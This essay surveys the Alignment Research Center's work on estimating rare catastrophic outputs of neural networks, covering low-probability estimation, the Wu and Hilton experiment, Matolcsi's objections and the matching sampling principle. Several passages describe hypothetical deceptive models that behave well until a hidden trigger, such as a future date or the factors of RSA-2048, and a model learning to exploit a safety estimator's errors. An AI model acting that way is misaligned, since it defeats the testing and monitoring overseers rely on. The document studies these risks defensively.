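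It is uncertain how much either a proof or a refutation of the conjecture would show. ARC admits that a verifier could satisfy the conjecture with advice that has no natural interpretation as pointing out structure, and thinks the statement is more likely to be "true for unsatisfying reasons" than false for such reasons. The sampling verifier that undermined the earlier draft is one such reason. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But one extremely rare family of unexplained circuits would be enough to make the conjecture false, so neither conclusion follows directly.

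A reader suggested that ARC should base the conjecture on what it cares about, with the surprising property being that a language model has a low average loss on text from some source. But this seems to reintroduce the problem with sampling. A random network predicts almost any text badly, so a verifier could distinguish it from the language model by measuring the loss on a moderate number of examples, without any explanation of how the model works. Property P avoids this problem because its violations are too rare to show up in a sample.

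## Low-probability estimation

People can disagree about what would falsify the claim that an AI model never behaves catastrophically, just as they can about the claim that it never deceives its users. ARC replaces the claim about catastrophic behavior with a numerical problem called low-probability estimation, the task of estimating how often a model produces some kind of output that is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

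The number depends on three choices:

- an input distribution D, which is a rule for drawing inputs at random
- a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x)
- a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads the output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.

The goal is to estimate the expected value of C(M(x)) when x is drawn from D. Since C returns only 0 or 1, this is the probability of a catastrophe. If 3 out of 1,000 equally likely inputs lead to catastrophic outputs, the probability is 0.003. "Never" means a probability of exactly zero. Developers who can't show that can aim for a probability low enough that a catastrophe is unlikely over all the times the model will run.

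The detector does the same job as the program that labelled answers deceptive or honest. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests building it from a weaker AI system that the developers trust. It would have more time than M, could question M about each part of a proposed action, and could flag anything it did not understand. The detector would need a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and it should almost never object to a useful, harmless model. ARC doesn't yet know how to build a detector that does both. But once someone has chosen D, M and C, the probability has a definite value, whether or not the detector captures what people care about.

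Developers could not simply run the detector on every output. It might take far longer to run than the model, and in an emergency there might be no safe action to fall back on when the detector flags an output.

### Why tiny rates matter

Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 random inputs and the detector never returns 1. If the true rate of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, this happens about 90% of the time. If the rate is one in a trillion, it happens almost always. The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although catastrophe is ten million times more likely in the first. A sample of n inputs is little help in measuring rates well below 1/n, because the number of catastrophes observed is nearly always zero. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% would take around 100 billion runs.

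The rates of rare behaviors matter partly because people use models so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even rare behaviors will occur when a model answers billions of queries a day.

The rate can also rise sharply when the inputs change. Users try things the developers did not think of, and some deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave. A deceptive model might misbehave only in a particular situation, like the model that behaves normally until 2032. Hilton describes how hard it would be to test for this. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably notice other details that didn't fit, such as an unlikely president. They could instead fill in the president's name and other unknown details at random. Almost all the articles would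 look fake, but a few might convince the model. The probability of misbehavior on this distribution would then be tiny but not zero, and a good enough estimator could detect it without anyone finding a convincing article.

The estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a well-meaning model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act. The deceptive model should therefore take catastrophic actions at a much higher rate, even if both models' rates are tiny.

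Developers could also train the model against the estimate, repeatedly adjusting D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe and M to lower it. In ordinary adversarial training, a team searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and trains the model on them, so training can't continue once the team stops finding such inputs. An estimator that can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling would still give developers a number to reduce.

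ARC applies this to the SmartVault. The tampering detector might catch a skilled robber, or the AI itself, only once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate that probability and reduce it, they might train the system to protect its sensors without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing a system's structure can help. Suppose someone inspects the detector and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold for the model's output. Suppose also that the structure of M and D shows that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability that all three hold is then

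10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this probability by brute force takes about 10¹⁸ samples, enough to expect one catastrophe. At a billion samples per second, this would take 32 years. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million samples, or 3 million in total. Both methods would then give only rough estimates, because each event is expected to occur just once. Expecting a hundred occurrences instead would multiply both sample counts by 100, leaving their ratio unchanged.

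The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the third condition always holds when the first two do, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. If the first two can never hold together, the true probability is zero. Three million samples would be unlikely to reveal either relation, because even two of the conditions would almost never hold at once. The estimator has to derive such relations from the structure of the model and the input distribution.

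Hilton's newspaper example could work the same way. One part of the network might check the president's name and two others might check other details, and the model would misbehave only if all three checks passed. The estimator could multiply the three probabilities without finding an article that passes all three checks.

### The 2024 experiment

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several estimation methods on a much simpler problem. It used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. A language model reads a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. These models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and always output the one with the highest logit.

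The "catastrophe" was the model outputting one particular token, such as "tree". The inputs were between 21 and 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including random English words, random Spanish words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Apart from any fixed text, each token was drawn independently. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, where the results were much the same.

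To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The measured values are still uncertain at the bottom of this range, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in the whole sample, so its measured probability could easily be off by half.

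Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce a one-in-a-million token at least once in about 6% of attempts, and a one-in-a-billion token in about one attempt in 15,000.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs "tree" exactly when the fifth input token is one that has a one-in-a-million probability under D. A tester can sample from a distribution that gives this token a probability of one half, which is 500,000 times as high. Half the samples then produce "tree", and each counts as 1/500,000 instead of 1, so the average over all samples is one in a million, which matches the true probability under D.

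In practice, the tester doesn't know which inputs matter, so Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target token's score. Their independent-token method makes tokens that raise the score more common at each position separately. It can miss combinations, such as when the score is high only if the last two tokens are the same. Their random-walk method can find such combinations because it changes one token at a time and tends to move towards inputs with a higher score.

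The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or scores on ordinary random inputs, then calculates how often the target token would have the highest score under that distribution. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The more sophisticated method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the list of numbers that the network computes just before the scores in each run into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, with a capturing a direction especially important for the target token. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the a from every run with the b from every other. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick lets it count those that produce the target token without checking each one. Estimating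 a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes around 10,000 samples instead of 100 million if the two parts contribute equally to the rare output, but there is no advantage if only one part matters.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so very rare tokens count as much as more common ones. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so each method's outputs were first adjusted with a fitted formula. The table shows the average losses over the eight distributions.

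| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess is a substitute for ordinary sampling, which almost never produces the target token. Importance sampling performed best at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition was clearly better than the constant guess, but its advantage fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

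Even the winning method was not very accurate. Its loss of 1.48 is the same as if every estimate were about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. The fitted formula also used the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which developers would not have for a real catastrophe.

### Why the winning method was not what ARC wanted

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. If the search fails, the estimate is zero, so the method has the same difficulty as a team looking for bad inputs by hand. Training a model to lower this estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training.

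Wu and Hilton give an example where this approach would fail. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If a model computed SHA-256, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. Treating the function as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Sampling did better than activation extrapolation in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), but the researchers remained more interested in extrapolation. For that reason, they did not try more advanced sampling methods, which the paper acknowledges might have done better than the two it tested. The experiment may therefore understate sampling's lead.

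Quadratic logit decomposition was only a small step towards what ARC wanted. It uses the values in the last layer without modelling how earlier layers produced them. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its performance improved but then levelled off, still worse than that of importance sampling. They concluded that the method was wrong to treat the two parts of the decomposition as independent. More samples could not correct this, and the method included no way to determine how the parts were related.

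ARC had proposed a method that treats the model and the detector as one large network, starts with a description of the input distribution, and works out an approximate distribution for the values at each layer in turn. Thomas Read found a two-layer network on which this method makes the same kind of mistake as the gate-by-gate method did with "x and not x". The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes it again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, but the estimator treats them as independent coin flips and puts the probability of a 1 at 50%.

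Considering all the layers together avoids this error but creates another problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 everywhere or to output 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A reasonable estimate of its average output is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to sets of internal values that some input could produce can't give a positive estimate without first establishing that the special input exists. If it also allows impossible sets, its estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own computations for consistency. ARC concluded that a good estimator may have to keep track of averages and correlations without assuming that any complete distribution fits them.

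Much of the later work on rare outputs still uses sampling or changes the source of randomness. Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, whereas Angell and colleagues study models whose outputs are partly random, so a prompt that usually gets a harmless answer may occasionally get a harmful one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) cites a method by Zixuan Liu and colleagues for estimating rare events in language models with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that Wu and Hilton described as more advanced versions of their own importance sampling. ARC went back to simpler networks, for which it could try to prove that an estimator does at least as well as sampling.

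### Matolcsi's objections

In 2025, David Matolcsi argued that low-probability estimation was unlikely to become useful in the form ARC was pursuing. He had spent a year at ARC and contributed some of the theory behind the 2024 experiment.

One of his objections uses an example similar to the three one-in-a-million conditions. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together about 8 times in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and nobody can deduce that correlation from the network because it is a fact about people.

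ARC answered that an estimator needs only the information the model has learned. If the model has learned about the correlation, that information is somewhere in its parameters and the estimator should find it. If not, the estimator doesn't need it to detect a plan that the model has made. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it meant giving up on predicting how often ordinary misbehavior would occur, since a model probably hasn't learned how often something will trigger that misbehavior.

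Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when 100 yes-or-no inputs satisfy 600 clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three inputs. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. This is a sensible estimate for randomly chosen clauses. But if the training process chose them so that at least one setting of the inputs satisfies them all, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 50,000 times higher. Finding that setting may be infeasible, but ARC points out that the training process had the information needed to choose the formula, and hopes that a second process running alongside it could collect this information for the estimator.

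Matolcsi said that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what it meant to know as much as the model or its training process. A scheming model might explicitly estimate the chance of seeing the signal it is waiting for, and this estimate would at least be a clear target. But extracting it from the model is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and working out probabilities over a whole distribution of inputs does not seem to help with that.

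He also doubted that anyone could construct the right training distributions. The attacker would have to describe a varied set of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to identify any input on which it would. Hilton's suggestion to randomise the unknown details partly answers this objection. ARC also notes that any procedure a testing team uses to generate inputs already defines a distribution, so the team could estimate the chance that the procedure produces misbehaviour instead of waiting for it to do so. Matolcsi also worried that a model trained to lower the estimate might learn to exploit the estimator's errors. In a discussion of the 2024 proposal, ARC's side had conceded that it was hard to know whether the estimates were reasonable, especially when training against them.

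An example that Matolcsi took from Christiano shows most clearly how small probabilities get lost in noise. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. There are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size, so a distribution that picks primes at random would almost never include the correct ones. Removing the model's plan would then change the probability of catastrophe by around 10⁻³⁰⁵. Any ordinary error in the estimate would be far larger, so training would have no usable signal.

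ARC accepts that this is a problem for simple versions of the method, and says that D must be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. For example, a tester could define D as the correct prime factors of RSA-2048 without knowing what they are. The model would misbehave on essentially every input from this distribution, so the signal would no longer be small. But the estimator would have to work this out without seeing such an input, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed method for doing so. Somebody would also have to suspect that the trigger involves RSA-2048. ARC hopes to cover triggers that no tester thinks of by understanding future inputs as well as the AI does, which again comes close to eliciting latent knowledge.

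Matolcsi worried most that the estimates might be impossible to make. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and trying to estimate the probability that it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he saw no hope of adding up their probabilities. If the model could also search the web, the probability would depend on what it found. ARC replied, as it had to the correlation objection, that the estimates need not be precise in absolute terms. Hilton has agreed that the method would eventually have to handle long outputs and calls to other programs, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

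ARC's reply is plausible for a model with a deliberate plan, because the plan has to be represented somewhere in the network. It is less helpful if a developer wants to know how often a model will go wrong by accident. It also replaces a well-defined target, the true probability, with an estimate that is as good as the model's own knowledge, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Who can check an estimate

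Low-probability estimation is a task, not a conjecture, so there is no single statement to prove or refute. Its advantage is that D, M and C together determine one correct answer. ARC listed "relatively objective success criteria" among its reasons for choosing the problem. Success is harder to judge objectively when the question is whether a model has honestly reported on a diamond.

The use of those criteria is limited by how many times the model can be run. Wu and Hilton could grade their methods because they found the true probabilities by running each model 65,536 times as often as they allowed the methods to. Other researchers can do the same if the model takes little enough compute to run and the output is not too rare. When probabilities are near 10⁻¹⁸, nobody can check an estimate this way, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would have only the estimate.

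People can still check much smaller probabilities if they build the test case themselves. Someone who plants a trigger in a model knows how often it will occur, and the probability for Read's two-layer network follows from its design. Success on such cases would show that an estimator can handle the kinds of structure its testers thought to include. But a developer would need a reason to expect the same accuracy on a trained model whose structure nobody designed.

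## The matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton ranked their estimation methods against each other, but ARC had no standard for when an estimate based on a network's structure was good enough. In 2025 it adopted ordinary sampling as that standard. Sampling works on any runnable program, and its typical error for a given number of runs is easy to calculate. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that an estimator working from a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given suitable advice about that structure. ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined.

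### The first version

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman builds the principle in stages, starting with an architecture M, which fixes a network's layout but not its parameters. Setting the parameters to θ gives a function M_θ that takes n bits and outputs a number. When the concern is catastrophe, M_θ is the AI model joined to the catastrophe detector, so it outputs 1 or 0.

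The goal is to estimate E[M_θ(x)], the average output of M_θ over all 2ⁿ inputs x. Although every string of bits gets equal weight, this setup can also cover realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, because the first part of M_θ can be a program that generates them from random bits.

The estimator G receives the parameters θ, an advice string π that explains the network's structure, and a tolerance ε, which sets how accurate the estimate has to be. In Neyman's first version, every architecture has an estimator G such that every θ has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's own length, for which three things hold at every ε above 0:

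1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run M_θ 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error, (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])², is at most ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Var is the variance, the average squared distance between an output and the mean output. If M_θ outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of M_θ. Its squared error may be at most 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, so its estimate must be within 0.005 of the true mean.

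Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs takes the time allowed to G, and the expected squared error of that average is ε² · Var. Sampling therefore meets the time limit and, on average over its random draws, the error limit. Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be true but uninteresting, because sampling would satisfy it.

The estimator is chosen before the parameters, so it has to work for every setting of them. The explanation π is chosen before the level of precision, so it has to work for both quick, rough estimates and slow, precise ones. Neyman limits the length of π mainly because ARC wants to learn it alongside θ, so processing π should take about as long as processing θ. He also thinks this length is enough, because an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

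### When the advice contains the answer

In this version, π could just contain the average output. G could then copy that number and make no error, even though π would explain nothing.

Neyman's repair starts from the idea that an estimator with a real explanation of a network should be able to answer many questions about it. He gives the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. Someone chooses π first and then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that context. The error requirement becomes

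E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over inputs within one context. Neyman calls the result ARC's mainline version of the principle.

For example, in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program should let people estimate how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing many games would take. Here the context is the position, and x is the random numbers the players use to choose between moves. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so even an explanation as large as the largest network could not list an answer for each.

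The repair only works if there are many contexts. With a ten-bit context, π could contain all 1,024 averages. Such a list would not establish the principle, which covers every architecture, including those with long contexts. But success on an architecture with few contexts would show little about whether anyone had explained the network.

G needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. The context might be a program that M_θ runs on x, and since π comes before c, G would have no advice about a program chosen to be as difficult as possible. Christiano's rule of thumb for such cases, from a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), is that a single explanation should be enough for typical questions about a network, but someone who picks a special question that takes n bits to specify may have to supply another n bits of advice.

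### Building the explanation during training

The mainline version would be true even if nobody could ever find the explanations. Neyman therefore adds a "train and explain" version, in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. G must match sampling on average over contexts and seeds.

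Since E has the seed, it can retrace every step of training. Neyman imagines E running in parallel with T and adding to π as training adds structure to θ. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which he considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

The mainline version is the special case where T and E have unlimited computing time. T can then search for the parameters that are hardest to explain, and E can search for the most helpful explanation.

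Access to training may be necessary as well as convenient. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that if someone obfuscated a network's parameters, no efficient analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. An observer who had watched the structure form during training would not need that analysis.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains.

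ARC has not settled what an explanation would look like. In a 2025 talk, Hilton said that formally it is just a string of bits, and that in ARC's practical algorithms it might be something like a decomposition of a matrix. Winer's best guess is that it is some kind of compression. Neyman sketches how this could work if ARC had an estimator that was accurate for any parameters that cannot be compressed, meaning that no program much shorter than the parameters can quickly rebuild them. For parameters that can be compressed, π would be the shorter program, and the estimator would work from π instead. He hopes that any structure that would make the estimator inaccurate also makes compression possible. Winer calls much of this thinking "half-baked" and says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

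### Narrower and bolder versions

The average-case version covers only networks with randomly drawn parameters. These networks have no learned structure for π to describe, so π can be empty. ARC has had most of its success with this version, including the work on random multilayer perceptrons in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

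Another version removes the tolerance by setting ε to 1. G can then run for about as long as a single run of M_θ, and its squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error of one random output. Neyman recovers finer tolerances by defining a larger network that averages the outputs of M_θ on m random inputs. This network has the same mean output as M_θ, 1/m of the variance, and m times the running time, so matching one run of it means matching m runs of M_θ. The two versions are almost equivalent, but the mainline version requires a single estimator that works for every m.

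Neyman also considers an architecture that can run any program, with θ as the program and a limit of one million steps. A solution for this case would establish the principle for every architecture, because any other network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its parameters.

If the program is instead the random context c, the estimator receives no advice about it. Every program then has some fixed chance of being drawn, so the average error can shrink to zero only if the error on each program does. The estimator would eventually have to be accurate on every program, presumably by searching for structure itself. Neyman calls this "arguably bold".

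Some versions of the principle set a higher standard than matching ordinary sampling. Hilton counts importance sampling as sampling and says that the strongest forms ARC is considering would require a mechanistic estimator to outperform every sampling method. Christiano's 2026 version is that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computing than estimates from the best empirical method.

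### Why the general target is only to match

Neyman explains the intuition with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate puts its average output at 0.5, but the true value is 0.49. For a random function of 100 bits, the average would almost certainly be within a trillionth of 0.5, so the gap must have a reason. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs would be enough to detect the gap, but wouldn't explain why it exists.

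One possible reason is that different gates share inputs, which gate-by-gate estimates don't account for. Given an explanation describing the shared inputs, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases, and by chance 502 of them output 1. The explanation is that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but nothing explains why the count is 502. The estimator has to run the circuit on as many of the 1,024 cases as it can and assume that half of the rest output 1. The table compares its typical error, in percentage points, with that of sampling, assuming the 1,024 outputs behave like coin flips.

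| Runs of the circuit | Sampling | Estimator with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The estimator's advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where sampling would need four times as many runs to match its accuracy. No estimator could do much better at that point, because the 512 unchecked outputs are effectively random. The principle would therefore be false if it required a tenfold smaller error for every network and every budget.

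ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure. The three independent one-in-a-million conditions were a simple example of such structure. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on structured ones.

The principle does not guarantee this, and for rare events its error requirement is very weak. Suppose the true rate of catastrophe is one in a trillion and G is allowed as much time as a million runs take. The variance is about 10⁻¹², so the squared error may be as large as 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻¹⁸. That allows an error of one in a billion, a thousand times the true rate, so an estimator that output zero would easily pass. Even a proof of the mainline version would therefore not solve low-probability estimation without the additional gains.

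### What "mechanistic" means

Hilton explains the word "mechanistic" by contrasting inductive and deductive reasoning. People who sample use inductive reasoning. When they see a large output on one input, they assume that whatever made it large is also present on other inputs, without finding out what it was. A mechanistic estimator has to use deductive reasoning, so it can generalize from one input to another only if it has identified what made the output large.

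Neyman shows how strict this is. Suppose the only available argument supports an estimate of 0 for the average output, but the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would answer 1. In Neyman's view, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, or about 0.0001 when n is 20. It counts the 100 inputs it ran as 1, but it has no structural evidence about the others, so it still counts them as 0.

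If the network does output 1 on every input, this answer is almost as wrong as possible. ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator would answer 1 once given it. The strictness is therefore reasonable only if something like Gowers's no-coincidence principle is true.

Winer's example uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰ (just over a billion).

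A sampler picks m numbers at random, adds up their values of λ, and divides by m. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, which makes its initial estimate 0. Under this assumption, computing λ for one number gives no information about the others, so the estimator adds up the same m values but divides by 2³⁰.

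Suppose m is 1,000, and 520 of the values are +1 and 480 are −1, so their sum is 40. The sampler's estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the values of λ behave like coin flips, S is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

Mathematicians have proved that the +1s and −1s balance in the long run, but not that the values are unrelated in the way the estimator assumes. Winer says that such an estimator could perform terribly if an assumption failed. ARC claims that there would then be a heuristic argument that corrects the estimate when given to the estimator as advice.

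ARC's researchers have suggested several ways to recognise a mechanistic method. Neyman offers the rule of thumb that it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says this is not entirely correct. The Liouville example shows why, since both estimators can use the same 1,000 random numbers and differ only in what they divide by. Winer explicitly allows randomness in choosing which parts of a system to examine. Conversely, someone could add up λ for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and divide by 1,000. That method uses no randomness, but it still relies on the other billion numbers resembling those.

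Replacing "mechanistic" with "deterministic" would make the principle precise but defeat its purpose, because a deterministic program can still choose its inputs by a fixed rule and generalize from them.

ARC's usual rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states this rule "for any object", so it applies to parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if it calculated the distribution of those samples mechanistically. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition uses a model's internal values, but it is not mechanistic by this standard because it assumes that the values in its sampled runs are representative.

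This rule is hard to apply to real data. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to count. Winer accepts counting for facts about the world because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nothing has optimized them to look good to people, whereas training has optimized the model's parameters to do so, and perhaps to fool people. This exception suits ARC's purpose, but it means that whether an inference is acceptable depends on whether its subject might be deceptive.

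Winer also associates the word with breaking a frightening object into parts that can't conspire. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but many neurons together may be complex enough. He therefore wants parts that are simple and independent, where "independent" means that a clever observer with limited computing power would see no correlation between them.

He suspects that this criterion is much weaker than the rule against generalizing, and his own example supports this. The sampler also adds up simple terms with no known relation between them, so it meets the criterion. An observer can also wrongly assume independence, as an estimator does when it treats the two layers of Read's network as unrelated.

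Hilton says that very few borderline cases remain and that ARC's researchers can usually say with confidence whether a method counts as "mechanistic". But he says they cannot yet define the word in a way that would let anyone else check. In cryptography, three separate definitions of semantic security turned out to be equivalent, but no such comparison is possible for "mechanistic" because there is not yet one definition for others to compare with their own.

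### Advice that nobody can verify

In the computational no-coincidence conjecture, the verifier must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives, which limits the effect of false advice. The matching sampling principle has no such requirement, so G may use π without checking it.

Neyman thinks this is acceptable, at least in the train-and-explain version. If E's explanations lead to accurate estimates on average, developers already have the guarantee they want and don't need to verify each explanation. Some true and useful advice can't be verified efficiently. For example, suppose T tries many settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this and record it in π, but it can't give G a short proof.

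Rejecting such advice could make G's estimate less accurate. Suppose the parameters are 1,000 bits long, and each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings gives an unrelated random function from 20 bits to 0 or 1. Most of these functions output 1 on between 49.9% and 50.1% of inputs. The most extreme one is likely to be about 1.8 percentage points away from 50%, and T might choose it. Sampling 10,000 inputs would typically give an error of half a percentage point. If G accepted only the advice that the function looks random, it would answer about 50% after the same number of runs, and its error would be about 1.8 points, more than three times as large.

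G could make up the difference by checking most of the million or so possible inputs. Neyman calculates that a version with verifiable advice would have to multiply G's time limit by the length of θ, which in this example raises it from 10,000 runs to 10 million. He prefers to let G trust the advice, partly because he does not expect the extra running time to be feasible for real networks.

This conflicts with Neyman's earlier statement that π should describe structure and leave the randomness for G to check. He acknowledges the tension. Under his refined rule, an explanation should not report accidents, but it may report unusual randomness that the training process selected.

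Neyman's argument is convincing when developers have written E themselves and run it alongside training. It is weaker for the mainline version, in which π can come from anywhere. He considers unverifiable advice acceptable there too, but someone who received a network and its explanation from another company would have no general way to tell whether the explanation was true.

### Which parts people can check

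Anyone with a particular estimator and kind of network can check the time and error requirements by proof or experiment. The vagueness of "mechanistic" matters little when a method clearly qualifies. Wu and colleagues, for example, call their procedures for random networks "sample-free" because the procedures run no samples through the network. A reader can therefore judge the result without deciding which borderline methods count as mechanistic.

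Refuting the principle would be harder. Someone would have to prove that, for some architecture, no mechanistic estimator works, and that requires a definition of "mechanistic". Similarly, mathematicians recognised individual algorithms for centuries without a definition, but they needed the definitions of the 1930s to prove that no algorithm can solve certain problems.

ARC used to consider treating some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no explanation. Christiano says in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. A mechanistic estimator should therefore be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing games with the same amount of compute. If it can't, ARC could not attribute the failure to missing facts about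 the outside world. Whether a success counts could still depend on the meaning of "mechanistic", which is undefined.

Suppose E plays many games while a chess program is training, and trains a second network to predict the chance of winning from any position. This network could serve as π. G would run it to get a quick estimate and, when the tolerance is small, play extra games from the position to improve that estimate. With suitable weights on the prediction and the game results, this method could meet the time and error requirements at every tolerance.

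ARC would reject this version because G generalizes from the games it plays. It is less clear whether ARC would reject a version in which G only runs the second network, because E then does all the sampling and the principle requires only G to be mechanistic. ARC plans to learn explanations by gradient descent, and Winer calls it "very loosely correct" to describe the plan as training a second model that is inherently honest. The rule against generalizing seems to exclude the chess predictor, because the only reason to trust it on a new position is that it was accurate on earlier ones. But ARC would need to extend that rule from G to the contents of π, and to say how a learned explanation differs from a learned predictor.

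## Tests on random and trained networks

ARC has tried its estimation methods on two kinds of network that it hopes are manageable: large untrained networks with random weights, and trained networks small enough to study by hand. The methods beat sampling on random networks with few layers but fall behind it on deep ones. The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

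### Why random networks come first

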